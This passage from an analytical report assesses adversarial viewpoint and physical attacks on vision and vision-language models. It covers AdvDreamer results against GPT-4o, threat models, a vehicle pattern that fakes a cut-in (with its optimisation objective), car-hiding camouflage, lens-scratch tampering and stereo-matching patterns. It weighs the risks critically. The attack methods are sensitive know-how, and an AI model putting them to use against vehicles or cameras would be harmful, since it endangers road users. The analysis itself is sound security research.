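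The search resembles ViewFool's in that it repeatedly samples from a distribution over six numbers. Its loss uses only the parts of the model that turn pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. The computer checks how well the picture matches "a photo of a" followed by each candidate label, and tries to make the correct match unlikely. Many vision-language models contain similar parts, so an attack on one has a fair chance of working on others.

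OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a public version of CLIP, had an accuracy of 98% on the original photographs, 63% after random turns and shifts, 54% over the learned distribution and 18% at the distribution's centre. As with ViewFool, random changes alone greatly reduced accuracy. Unlike ViewFool's distributions, the learned distribution reduced it only slightly more than random changes did, and the search had a large added effect mainly at the centre.

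OpenAI's GPT-4o was harder to attack. Ruan and colleagues had no access to the model's internals, so they prepared the pictures using OpenAI's CLIP and relied on them to fool GPT-4o as well. GPT-4o's accuracy in answering questions about the pictures fell from 75% on the originals to 50% at the centre of the distribution found by the search. Random changes alone lowered it to 56%, so the search accounted for only 6 of the 25 points lost.

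The supplement to the conference version, *Advdreamer Unveils* (2025), compares AdvDreamer more directly with earlier methods. Pictures made with ViewFool fooled OpenCLIP 45% of the time and GPT-4o 4.5% of the time, while AdvDreamer's pictures fooled them 82% and 38% of the time. AdvDreamer may find views that are much harder for the models, or its pictures may contain convincing mistakes about the object's shape, which a plausibility score won't necessarily catch. In the second case, GPT-4o would be misreading a picture of an object that doesn't exist.

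The physical test helps decide between these readings. Ruan and colleagues filmed 12 real objects in the poses that AdvDreamer had found, which gave 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP was right on all the ordinary photographs, none of the generated pictures and 51% of the video frames. About half of the effect disappeared in the move from generated pictures to real objects. Imprecise camera positioning may explain some of that loss. The results also varied widely between objects. *Advdreamer Unveils* reports that OpenCLIP recognised the fire truck in 1% of frames and the police van in 25%, but the forklift in 85% and the shoe in all of them. The test again included no random poses for comparison.

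GPT-4o dates from 2024, and at least one result suggests that newer models understand viewpoints much better. *VISTA* (2026) gave two models sets of pictures of 10 household appliances and 58 of their parts and asked which side was the front. GPT-4o was right 56% of the time, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, was right 93% of the time. Finding the front of a dishwasher from six neat views is very different from naming an object at the worst angle a computer can find, so we can't infer much from this result about how GPT-5.4 would do under attack. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), most vision-language models became substantially worse at judging how far a task had progressed when the pictures to compare came from different viewpoints. The drops were especially large for small and medium-sized models, which are the most likely to fit on a robot or in a camera.

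So the first condition, that the model has failing views, clearly holds for the classifiers of 2022 and the CLIP-type models of 2024. It very probably still holds for the best models of late 2026, if only because a model with no failing views would have to be right from every recognisable angle. None of these experiments measured how common these models' failing views are.

### How hard it is to find one

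Computing power is no obstacle to an attacker. On a single gaming graphics card, ViewFool took about 6.5 hours to train the NeRF for one object and 4.5 hours to search it. AdvDreamer was 40 times faster, taking about 16.5 minutes per photograph on the same type of card. An attacker who plans to use a particular van can also take as many pictures of it as the search requires.

An attacker who can test pictures freely could find even rare failures. If a model fails on only 1 in 1,000 of the permitted views, testing 5,000 at random, the number ViewFool uses for one object, would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one failure. The attacker would still need to search around each failure to find one that persists after a small change of position.

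A manufacturer would like to find every region of views that a model gets wrong, which is harder than finding the one region an attacker needs. ViewFool searches with a single bell curve, which tends to settle on one region. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises it for failing to find a diverse set of views. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) replaced the single curve with a mixture of several, which can cover several regions at once. Even then, a search that finds no failing views does not prove that the model has none.

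An outsider's main difficulty is getting access to the model. Many products build on public models, and an attacker can download one of those and spend as long as they like searching for views it gets wrong. But outsiders can't normally see the confidence scores of a car or security camera, so they can only find views that fool another model and rely on those views transferring to the target.

Dong and colleagues learned distributions of views that fool ResNet-50, and views drawn from them also fooled nine other classifiers, at rates from 60% to 90%. The paper doesn't report how often those nine misclassified random views, so it is hard to tell how much the search helped. If their error rate on random views was around 50%, as it was for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the search raised it by about 10 percentage points for the most resistant classifier and about 40 for the least resistant.

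The AdvDreamer experiments do include random baselines. The vision-language model BLIP-2 correctly labelled 57% of randomly changed pictures, 32% of pictures at the centres of distributions that Ruan and colleagues had learned on OpenCLIP, and 19% when they ran the search on BLIP-2 itself. Most of the search's advantage over random changes therefore transferred from OpenCLIP to BLIP-2. For GPT-4o, the advantage was only 6 points, so an outsider might do nearly as well by trying odd angles.

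The second condition therefore holds easily for anyone who can run the target model or a closely related one. For a closed system, it depends on how similar the attacker's substitute model is to the target and how often the target misreads random views. An attacker hardly needs to search if the target misreads half of them, but if it rarely fails, the attacker would have to rely on views that fool the substitute also fooling the target.

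## Who might attack, and what must hold for harm to follow

Someone who has found a view that a model gets wrong still needs a reason to use it and a way to present it to a real camera. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. It is useful mainly for ruling out attacks that a particular attacker would not or could not carry out. For example, someone who resents robotaxis but has no copy of their software cannot use an attack that requires one.

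### The parts of a threat model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the vocabulary that the US standards agency NIST currently uses for attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goal. An availability breakdown stops other people from using a system reliably, an integrity violation makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, and a privacy compromise extracts information about the model or its training data. Most viewpoint attacks are integrity violations, specifically evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and manipulates its input during use. Someone who dodges a camera to protect their own privacy is also committing an integrity violation in these terms, because NIST's "privacy" category covers only information extracted from the model.

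NIST adds a grey-box category, between white-box and black-box, for attackers with partial knowledge of the model. It would include an attacker who knows which public model a manufacturer started from but not how the manufacturer trained it afterwards.

Access means what the attacker can do to the model or its inputs. NIST lists six capabilities, including control of the training data and of the source code. A viewpoint attack needs only control over the inputs to the trained model, which for a camera means arranging what stands in front of it or where it points. Query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, helps the attacker find a viewpoint that works. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That many are easy to send to an online service but laborious to run against a car, where each query might mean driving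 past the object again.

NIST's taxonomy has no separate heading for physical reach, but physical reach matters a great deal in viewpoint attacks. If a car's software misreads a van only from directly overhead, an attacker on the street can do little to exploit the error.

The last part is how inconspicuous the attacker must be. Gilmer and colleagues describe a site where cameras scan for the faces of banned people while guards watch for suspicious behaviour. A banned person can change their face as much as they like, as long as it still looks real and mostly uncovered to the guards. If there are no guards, they can wear a mask. The same reasoning applies to viewpoint. A guard would probably ignore someone who looks away from a camera, but not someone who climbs up to turn it.

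### Five possible attackers

The table fills in these parts for five hypothetical attackers.

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge of the model | Access | Physical reach | Need to go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | Stop or embarrass automated cars | None | Can watch how the cars behave | The street, perhaps a vehicle | Low |
| Fraudster staging crashes | A collision that an insurer blames on the car | Little | Might own or hire the same car | Own vehicle | High, before and after |
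| Person avoiding a security camera | No alarm, or no match to their identity | Usually none | Usually none | Own body, sometimes the camera | Depends on who is watching |
| Competitor | Damage to a rival's service or reputation | Expert, with similar models of its own | Can buy or ride in the product | Wide, through staff or hired help | Very high |
| State | Disrupt transport, or hide people from cameras | Possibly complete, through theft | Possibly a stolen copy | Wide | Usually high in peacetime |

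A vandal's goal is the easiest to meet, because any visible failure will do. A fraudster needs the wrong label to cause a collision that is serious enough for a claim but mild enough to avoid serious injury. The car may also have recorded the whole approach. Given these constraints, staging a crash with a human driver looks simpler.

A person avoiding a camera needs no equipment but gets no feedback, and may learn that the attempt failed only when someone stops them. A competitor's engineers could search their own models for views that cause errors, and there is a fair chance that those views would also fool the target model, but being caught could harm the company far more than the attack would help it. A state might steal the target model, but if it can break into a manufacturer's systems deeply enough to do that, it may have more direct ways to do damage.

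### A chain of five conditions

For a viewpoint attack to cause harm, five conditions must all hold:

1. The model has failing views.
2. The attacker can find one.
3. The attacker can bring it about in front of the real system.
4. The error survives the rest of the system, including other sensors, later software and any human supervisor.
5. Simpler sabotage is less attractive to this attacker.

An attacker who uses a view-dependent object or tampers with a camera creates a failing view instead of exploiting an existing one. For these attacks, the first two conditions are that some arrangement would cause the error and that the attacker can work out that arrangement.

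The experiments with ViewFool and AdvDreamer support the first two conditions, at least for an attacker who can run the target model. There is less evidence on the third. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies, published between 2019 and 2025, of attacks on the perception systems of self-driving cars. They list limited real-world testing among the main gaps.

The fifth condition concerns the attacker's choice, not what is possible. A research report from UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute, explains that a physical attack on self-driving cars can succeed very often in tests and still pose little everyday risk, because attackers may avoid methods that are conspicuous, expensive or awkward to set up. But someone who wants publicity or enjoys the puzzle may pick a difficult method anyway.

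Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one will probably fail even though each is likely to hold. At 50% each, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. Uncertainty about the individual conditions also accumulates. If an assessor can say only that each probability lies between 60% and 90%, the chance that all five hold could be anywhere from 8% to 59%.

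The phrase "given that the earlier ones hold" matters because the conditions are not independent. If a model fails from many viewpoints, an attacker can find one more easily and doesn't have to place the object as precisely. A model that misses an object over a wide range of angles will probably also miss it in many consecutive video frames, which makes the error harder for a tracker to correct.

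Suppose half of all systems are weak and half are strong. Conditions 2, 3 and 4 each have a 90% chance of holding in a weak system and a 10% chance in a strong one. Averaged over all systems, each condition has a 50% chance, and multiplying these averages gives a 12.5% chance that all three hold. The correct figure is (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2, or 36.5%. Treating the conditions as independent would understate the risk almost threefold and hide that nearly all of it comes from the weak systems.

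Dependence between the conditions can also lower the risk. For the state with a stolen model, the break-in makes a failing view easy to find, so the second condition becomes more likely. But the same break-in may also make other kinds of sabotage easy, which would make the fifth condition less likely.

These figures are for a single attacker. If every condition holds for 1 would-be attacker in 1,000, a city with several thousand of them should still expect a few successful attacks. These would probably come in clusters, because any attacker could use a failing view once it was published, until a software update stopped them all.

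### Why not just knock over the sign?

Gilmer and colleagues mainly object to the fifth condition. They consider an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction with a stop sign. Altering the sign subtly enough to fool only the software takes effort and expertise, and may not work on the real car. Knocking the sign over or covering it with a bag requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. They were criticizing research on barely visible changes to images, but the argument applies equally to viewpoint attacks. Someone who wants to disrupt traffic with a truck can leave it across the lane instead of calculating the angle at which cars will misread it.

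In late 2026, a man in Denver stopped Waymo robotaxis by pulling up in front of them in a Toyota Corolla, hemmed them in with traffic cones and threw eggs at them, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxi For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police linked him to about 30 eggings since September. Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000. Tangermann says the cars are programmed to treat cones as marking a no-go zone, so the trap works because the software recognises the cones correctly. The man's motive is unknown. His car is registered to a company that supplies vehicles to drivers for Lyft, a rival of Waymo, but this does not show that any competitor was involved.

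Cones only stop a car, whereas an obstacle the software misses could cause a collision. A missing stop sign could too, if the car can't cope without it. If manufacturers make cars robust to such crude sabotage, subtler attacks will become relatively more attractive.

Defenders of the research can point to several advantages of a viewpoint attack, including deniability. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny, and a truck parked as part of an attack could pass for one that was just badly parked. Deniability would matter a lot to a competitor or a state, but not much to a vandal. The man in Denver worked in the open, and the district attorney's office did not charge him because it saw no damage. Crude sabotage can be deniable too, since a stop sign on the ground might have blown over.

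A viewpoint attack is also repeatable, since the same parked truck can mislead one car after another. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues in a separate passage of the same paper that security depends not only on how often errors occur but also on whether they are easy to find, common to many models and highly repeatable. But a fallen sign also affects every car until somebody puts it back up, so the viewpoint attack does better only if it lasts longer because nobody notices it. Each further crash makes the innocent explanation less believable and gives the manufacturer another recording to train on. Judging by Alcorn and colleagues' results, such training would probably fix the error for that particular truck. An attacker therefore can't count on the attack staying both deniable and repeatable for long.

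An attack that uses an oddly parked truck might harm only automated cars, because people can see the truck and drive round it. That would suit someone who wants to discredit a robotaxi company. Cones are also fairly selective, because a human driver can get out and move them.

An attack that fools software but not people is more useful against licence-plate readers. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a driver who alters a plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. They argue that people can review the photograph and anyone wrongly fined can go to court, so the driver would do better with a spray or cover that also defeats human reviewers. This argument is weaker for cameras that log every passing plate in a searchable database, as The Blaze describes Flock's cameras doing, because anyone checking each entry is unlikely. A driver who wants to stay out of the database without being pulled over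 would want a plate that a police officer can read but the software can't.

Some people outside academia are trying to cause errors that only machines make. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* describes a license plate pattern by Benn Jordan, a musician and engineer, that makes plate-reading software misread or miss the plate while people can still read it. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* adds that using it in Florida could be a crime. The pattern is not a viewpoint attack, because it alters the plate's surface and doesn't depend on viewing angle.

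Finally, an adversarial viewpoint leaves no altered object behind. Investigators can see that a sign with stickers on it was tampered with, but they learn nothing from an ordinary van that has driven away. Projected images also leave no altered object, and the attacker doesn't have to search for an angle at which the system fails. *MobilBye* (2019) used a projector on a drone to show false traffic signs to a commercial driver-assistance system in a moving car. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* points out that the images researchers projected briefly onto the road and nearby objects left no physical evidence of tampering. But an attacker's van has to be there when the car passes, and the car may well record the van and its number plate. A lenticular sign is worse for the attacker, because it is a custom-made object that stays on the street.

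These advantages give a vandal almost no reason to use a viewpoint attack on a car. They give a competitor or a state some reason, if one or two incidents would be enough. The objection is much weaker for someone avoiding a security camera, because the viewpoint attack may itself be the easy option. Turning one's head takes little effort and looks innocent. Even so, some people prefer blunter methods. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes a man who waves at passing drivers while he blocks a plate-reading camera with a sign attached to a rake.

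### What has happened outside research

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone outside research using an adversarial viewpoint or a view-dependent object to make a car, robot or security camera misread something that a person in the camera's position could read correctly. People have almost certainly turned security cameras aside many times, but that kind of tampering is different because it works just as well against a human guard watching a screen.

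The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures, contains reports of fooled road-sign software. Two of them, IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) and Hackread's *'Optical Adversarial Attack' uses low-cost projector to trick AI* (2021), describe demonstrations by researchers. A UC Irvine announcement (2025) about multicoloured stickers on stop and speed-limit signs also describes a demonstration by researchers. None of these attacks depends on an unusual viewpoint.

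*Position* (2024), a paper on how to report AI security incidents, lists failing perception modules in autonomous vehicles among reports of attacks on real systems. The list gives no details of who caused the failures or how, so it is not evidence of a viewpoint attack.

Attackers have attacked face recognition systems for money. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, when people were trying to claim unemployment benefits by fraud. The attempts included masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. According to US prosecutors, a man in New Jersey later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, cites losses of over $77 million from an attack on face recognition at a foreign tax authority.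 The attackers fed the system a generated video through a virtual camera app, according to *Camera hijack attack on facial recognition system*, so the position of a real camera did not matter.

Vassilev and colleagues also describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. The researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods that dominate research. Real attackers do exploit weaknesses in machine learning, but these cases suggest that they rarely use a more complex method than they need.

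The closest everyday equivalent to a viewpoint attack is a type of licence-plate cover. Glorioso, in *I-Team*, describes plastic covers that leave the plate clearly visible from directly behind the car but obscure it from the side, where toll and red-light cameras often sit. Police at the George Washington Bridge, between New York and New Jersey, told Glorioso they had made at least a dozen arrests for illegally covered plates in thirty days. Florida's law, as published by the Florida Senate, bans materials that interfere with a plate's "angular visibility". Drivers who use these covers exploit the camera's angle, as the designer of a lenticular sign would, but they don't exploit a weakness in the software, because a person standing where the camera is couldn't read the plate either.

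The covers may not work well. *LAPD Test Finds License Plate Covers, Sprays Ineffective* (The Truth About Cars, 2010) describes a Los Angeles police test in which a plate shield combined with sun glare reduced the legibility of rear plates by 38%. When cars drove away from the sun, every image was clear, whichever product the driver had used. A spokesman for a company that runs red-light cameras told Glorioso that the company very rarely failed to identify a vehicle's owner.

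Plain obstruction is a much bigger problem. Streetsblog NYC's *City begins long process of making it harder to evade speed cameras* (2023) cites city data showing that speed cameras failed to read more than 7% of plates in August 2022, although dirt and wear presumably account for some of those. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* mentions a more elaborate device, a plate frame shown at the CES technology fair in 2026 that hides the whole plate when the driver uses an app.

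The lack of confirmed viewpoint attacks is decent evidence against widespread use, but it can't rule out a handful of attempts. MIT, which runs an incident tracker based on the AI Incident Database, warns that reporting is voluntary and the sample is therefore biased. An adversarial viewpoint is also unusually easy to mistake for an accident. If each attack had an independent 10% chance of being recognised and reported (another invented number), the chance that none would appear in the record would be about 35% for ten attacks and about 0.5% for fifty.

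## Attacks on driving systems

There is no confirmed viewpoint attack on a car outside research, so the evidence that one could work comes from experiments. The most relevant experiments are from 2026. One team edited recorded drives on a computer, another photographed a full-size car, a third filmed a car through a damaged camera cover, and a fourth made a real vehicle brake. The tests differ in how close their conditions were to those on an ordinary road. This matters a great deal for the third condition, that the attacker can cause the error in the real system.

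### A fixed pattern that seems to move

A tracker tends to smooth over an error that lasts for only one frame, so an attacker who wants a car to brake needs errors that fit together over several frames. Ju and colleagues produce them with a pattern fixed to a vehicle's bodywork. When another car passes in ordinary driving, its camera views the pattern from a steadily changing angle, and at each new angle its detector places the patterned vehicle slightly further to one side. The tracker treats these shifts as movement, the prediction module extends the movement into the road ahead, and the planner brakes because the vehicle seems to be cutting in. The planner might also abandon an overtaking manoeuvre, which would suit an attacker who only wants to stay in front.

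The attacker needs a vehicle to carry the pattern but never touches the victim's car. The main version of the attack also requires white-box access to the victim's detector.

The design process starts by looking for the most disruptive false movement. A computer feeds invented tracks with different directions and step sizes into a planner and keeps the one that disturbs the planned path most. Ju and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's planner, so a real attacker would have to use a substitute for this step. The computer then adjusts the pattern to make the following quantity as large as possible:

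d₁ + d₂ + d₃ − λ · [ (d₂ − d₁ − s)² + (d₃ − d₂ − s)² ]

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the shifts in the vehicle's detected position in three consecutive frames, measured in the chosen direction from its detected position without the pattern. The shift should grow by the step size s from one frame to the next, and λ sets the penalty for departing from s. Other terms keep the vehicle's detected size, heading and confidence score close to normal so that the detector doesn't lose the vehicle.

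Suppose s is 0.2 m and λ is 10. A pattern that shifts the vehicle by 0.5 m in each of three frames has a total shift of 1.5 m, but a penalty of 0.8 reduces its score to 0.7. A pattern that shifts it by 0.1, 0.3 and then 0.5 m has a total shift of only 0.9 m but no penalty, so it scores higher. The growing shift is also more useful to the attacker because it makes the vehicle seem to be moving sideways, whereas a vehicle that always appears half a metre too close seems to be staying in its lane.

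Small errors in position can become large errors in the predicted path. In the main tests, the average shift in position grew from 0.12 m in the first frame to 0.52 m in the third. The prediction module extended this drift into the future, so the vehicle's predicted path was wrong by about 3 m on average.

### Where the 87.5% comes from

Ju and colleagues tested the attack on 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a public dataset of drives recorded by cars with six cameras. They digitally added the pattern to a vehicle in the recorded images and ran one of three bird's-eye-view detectors on them. They then fed the detections to one of two pipelines, each with its own tracker, prediction module and planner. An attack succeeded if the car braked at 3 m/s² or more within the three frames. Braking at 3 m/s² is firm and slows a car by about 11 km/h each second, but an emergency stop on a dry road is closer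 to 8 m/s².

The abstract gives a success rate of "up to 87.5%", which means seven successes in eight scenarios. In all eight, the patterned vehicle was a van ahead and to the right, travelling in the same direction as the victim. The team designed the pattern on these same scenarios, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would work anywhere else. The sample is also so small that, even ignoring the overlap between design and test, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%.

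The 87.5% success rate is the highest among the ten categories the team tested this way, which had between 4 and 19 scenarios each. Across all ten, the attack succeeded in 75 of 100 scenarios. Even if the true rate were 75% in every category, there would be roughly a 90% chance that at least one would reach 87.5% by luck.

The other 120 scenarios, which involve SUVs and sedans ahead and to the right, provide a fairer test because the team used cross-validation, testing each pattern only on scenarios that were not used to design it. Averaged over the three detectors, the success rate was 55.3% with one pipeline and 62.2% with the other. Results were erratic for patterns designed on only a few scenarios and stabilized at about 35 to 40 scenarios, so an attacker who wanted a reusable pattern would need data from many similar encounters.

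These rates still apply only to favourable situations. The team kept scenarios in which the vehicle stayed in view, ahead of the victim and close to its planned path without already blocking it. They then chose frames between which the viewing angle changed enough. Without the angle requirement, success against the detector BEVDet fell from 57.5% to 35.0% with one pipeline and from 65.0% to 51.7% with the other. The study doesn't estimate what share of everyday encounters would meet these conditions.

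It also has no random pattern for comparison. The nearest substitute is a version of the attack without the term that rewards large shifts. This version shifted the vehicle's apparent position by only 0.12 m in the third frame, yet it still led to hard braking in 15.8% and 23.3% of scenarios. Some of the braking in the main tests may therefore have little to do with the false movement. Subtracting these rates from the full attack's results against the same detector still leaves a large effect of about 42 percentage points in both pipelines.

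Success dropped without the angle requirement, which suggests that the attack depends on changing angles. Ju and colleagues also found larger shifts in scenarios where the angle changed more. However, researchers can't vary one factor at a time in recorded drives. The pattern also grows in the picture as a car approaches, and in some of the tests the attack was stronger at short range, so distance may account for some of the shifts. Driving almost straight at the patterned vehicle could help separate the two effects, because the distance would change a lot and the angle very little.

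The attack's biggest practical weakness is that it transfers poorly between detectors. The table shows the average shift in the third frame, in metres, for patterns designed on one detector and tested on the same one or another. A negative number means the vehicle seemed to move the wrong way.

| Detector used for the design | Tested on BEVDet | Tested on BEVDepth | Tested on FastBEV++ |
|---|---|---|---|
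| BEVDet | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| BEVDepth | −0.09 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| FastBEV++ | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The largest shift after transfer between detectors was 0.13 m, about the same as for the version not designed to produce a large shift. Ju and colleagues don't report how often transferred patterns caused braking, but an attacker without a copy of the victim's detector should probably expect poor results. Patterns transferred much better between vehicle types. One designed for a sedan produced a shift of 0.35 m on an SUV when the detector was the same.

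Nobody has yet tried this attack with a real vehicle. Recorded images also don't change when the victim brakes, so the next frame still shows the view from a car that kept going. The abstract describes a parked vehicle that makes passing cars brake hard, but Ju and colleagues group their scenarios by direction of travel and give no separate result for parked vehicles. They name Tesla as an example of a camera-based system, but both of their pipelines have separate modules, unlike Tesla's end-to-end model.

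### Hiding a car from every angle

View-robust camouflage is meant to cause the same error when seen from any side. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage that makes a car disappear from the map that a bird's-eye-view detector builds. It is not a viewpoint attack, but it is a useful comparison because the team tested it on a real car.

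The team used a simulator to produce the same street scene with and without the car, and compared the detector's internal maps of the two. A computer then adjusted the camouflage until the maps were as similar as possible around the car. When it compared the whole maps instead, the camouflage had almost no effect, because the car takes up only about 3% of the map and irrelevant differences elsewhere outweighed those around the car.

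In simulation, the camouflage lowered the average precision of the target detector, BEVFormer, from 0.618 to 0.191. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the vehicles with fewer false alarms. Four other versions of BEVFormer, which the team had not used to design the camouflage, scored between 0.51 and 0.75 without it and between 0.29 and 0.38 with it.

The detector's score still varied widely with viewpoint, from 0.001 to 0.641 across 24 combinations of angle and distance. The highest score was slightly above the average for ordinary paint, so the camouflage apparently had no effect from that position. A pattern designed to work from everywhere can therefore still fail from some positions that a moving car passes through.

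For the physical test, Lyu and colleagues covered a full-size Audi with the camouflage and recorded it from a platform carrying six cameras, at various distances and angles. They counted a success when a detector found the car in ordinary paint but not in camouflage. The success rate was 49.6% for BEVFormer, the model they had designed the camouflage against, and between 42% and 64% for three others. An older camouflage reached 29 to 43% on the same four models. They did not test a harmless but equally colourful design for comparison, so some of the effect may come from the car looking unusual.

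The test also counted a detection as a miss if the detected box overlapped too little with the car's true position, so the detectors may have detected some of the "missing" cars but put them in slightly the wrong place. The test didn't include a tracker or planner, so it can't show whether a car would have failed to brake. A tracker could fill short gaps between detections, but real misses cluster at particular angles, which makes long runs of misses more likely than if they were random. If a detector missed half of all frames at random, the chance of it missing a given ten in a row would be about 1 in 1,000.

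This camouflage transferred much better than Ju and colleagues' pattern did, and its highest physical success rate was on a version of BEVDet, a detector not used to design it. This is probably largely because the attacks have different requirements. An attacker can hide a car just by weakening the evidence that it is there. To fake a cut-in, the attacker must shift the car's detected position a few tenths of a metre in the right direction, and further with each frame, while keeping the rest of the detection normal. Ju and colleagues suggest that their pattern failed to transfer because detectors differ in how they turn images into maps and boxes.

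Lyu and colleagues also retrained the models on 500 simulated samples of the camouflaged car. The target model's score on that car rose from 0.191 to 0.615, almost the same as for ordinary paint. A smaller version's score rose only from 0.285 to 0.479, well below its 0.721 for ordinary paint. The test used the same camouflage as the retraining, so it doesn't show that the models would resist a new one. A related model, which marks the area vehicles occupy, scored 0.614 on the camouflaged car after retraining, higher than the 0.509 it had scored on the ordinary car before. This suggests the retraining partly taught the models to recognise one particular car in one simulator.

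### Tampering with the sensors

To tamper with a camera, an attacker needs physical access to the victim's car but doesn't have to alter any object on the road. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies small scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover. The scratches have almost no effect until a compact bright light, such as a headlight, shines through them and produces a streak in the image.

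A streak can change the apparent distance of a vehicle because a single camera doesn't measure distance directly. Software estimates it from clues such as the vehicle's outline, its shading and where it meets the road. A bright streak close to the vehicle disturbs these clues, and the software can't distinguish a streak produced by the lens from a line that is actually on the street.

The attacker needs unattended access to the camera for about as long as a car might be left parked or at a garage. They also need approximate details of the camera and a model similar to the car's to test designs on, but not the weights of the car's own model. They can then leave. The attack affects only that car, but can do so repeatedly until someone replaces the part.

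He and colleagues first simulated the effect on 892 frames from nuScenes. In three models that estimate distance for every point in an image, the streaks made a vehicle appear up to 32% closer to the camera or 36% farther away than it was. For a vehicle 20 m away, those errors are about 6 and 7 m. Models that detect whole vehicles were more resistant, with shifts of at most 8.5%, but in daylight they missed 6 to 8% of the vehicles they had previously detected. Random scratches moved the average estimate by less than 8% in the models that estimate distance for every point and less than 1.5% in those that detect whole vehicles. Streaks designed for an attack are therefore more harmful than accidental scratches, though accidental scratches can also cause errors.

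An attacker has to damage the camera before knowing which vehicles it will encounter, so the team tested some designs on new scenes and new vehicles at similar distances and directions. The shift was 24% to 92% of its original size, depending on the model, the time of day and whether the design was meant to make the vehicle look closer or further away.

For the physical test, the team put two cameras side by side, one with a clean cover and one with a damaged one, and filmed a white SUV driving towards them. The effect was strongest when the SUV was about 15 to 30 m away. The damage shifted the SUV's estimated distance by about 4.7 m during the day and 7.0 m at night. He and colleagues compare this with 2.7 m for an earlier attack that placed an extra optical part in front of the camera, and about 10 m for two attacks that altered the scene or the target vehicle, though the experiments differ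 too much for a strict ranking. When the SUV's lights were off at night, the two cameras differed by less than 2% on average, which is good evidence that the light triggers the error.

The damage can also cause a more obvious failure, where the detector misses a vehicle entirely. In a separate night test with headlights pointing straight at the cameras, the detector missed the vehicle in every frame from the damaged camera and in 6.1% of frames from the clean one.

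None of these tests included a planner or brakes. He and colleagues didn't test cameras behind a windscreen, where many cars have their main forward camera. The streak depends strongly on the gap between the scratch and the lens. In their calculations, increasing this gap from 13 to 20 mm shortened the streak by about a third. A windscreen's curvature and coatings would change the streak further. The physical results therefore apply mainly to exposed cameras, or to cameras with their own small cover.

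In *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, Laskov (2026) reports that researchers from Munich presented another tampering attack, called Perspective-Shift, in August 2026. It works on lidar or cameras and requires the attacker to attach something to the outside of the sensor. Laskov gives no test setting, error sizes or success rates, so his account does not show how dangerous the attack is.

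The attack on lidar matters because lidar can serve as an independent check on the cameras. An attacker who can reach a car's cameras can often reach its lidar too, since both need a clear view out of the car. But misleading both sensors in the same way should be considerably harder than misleading either one, because the false readings would have to place an object in the same location.

### Two cameras and one wrong distance

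A stereo camera consists of two cameras a short distance apart. Each sees an object from a slightly different viewpoint, so the object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images. The software matches points between the images, measures the difference in position (called the disparity) and calculates the distance:

distance = focal length × gap between the cameras / disparity

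Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 12 cm apart. An object 10 m away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the software matches the wrong points and measures 16 pixels, it places the object at 7.5 m. If it measures 8 pixels, it places the object at 15 m. The same 4-pixel error causes a larger distance error in the second case because distance is inversely proportional to disparity.

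*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this matching step. If a surface has many similar-looking features, the software can pair a feature in one image with the wrong copy in the other. The attacker needs no machine learning expertise and no contact with the victim's car, but must place a suitable pattern in view of both cameras. The attack misled two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that combines stereo images with lidar. With one commercial stereo camera, it could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m further away or 12 m closer.

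The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that when the researchers projected a pattern onto the back of another vehicle, the perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. Simulations produced the effect at speeds of up to 40 km/h. One driving demonstration is not enough to estimate how often the attack would trigger braking in varied traffic.

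It is debatable whether this is a viewpoint attack. The mechanism is similar, because the error depends on matching two viewpoints, which a single camera doesn't do. But it doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds, because the surface isn't designed to look different from different angles and nobody has moved or altered the cameras.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the University of Florida that these errors "can also happen naturally", for example with the regular bars of a fence. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to fix the problem even if it considers an attack very unlikely.

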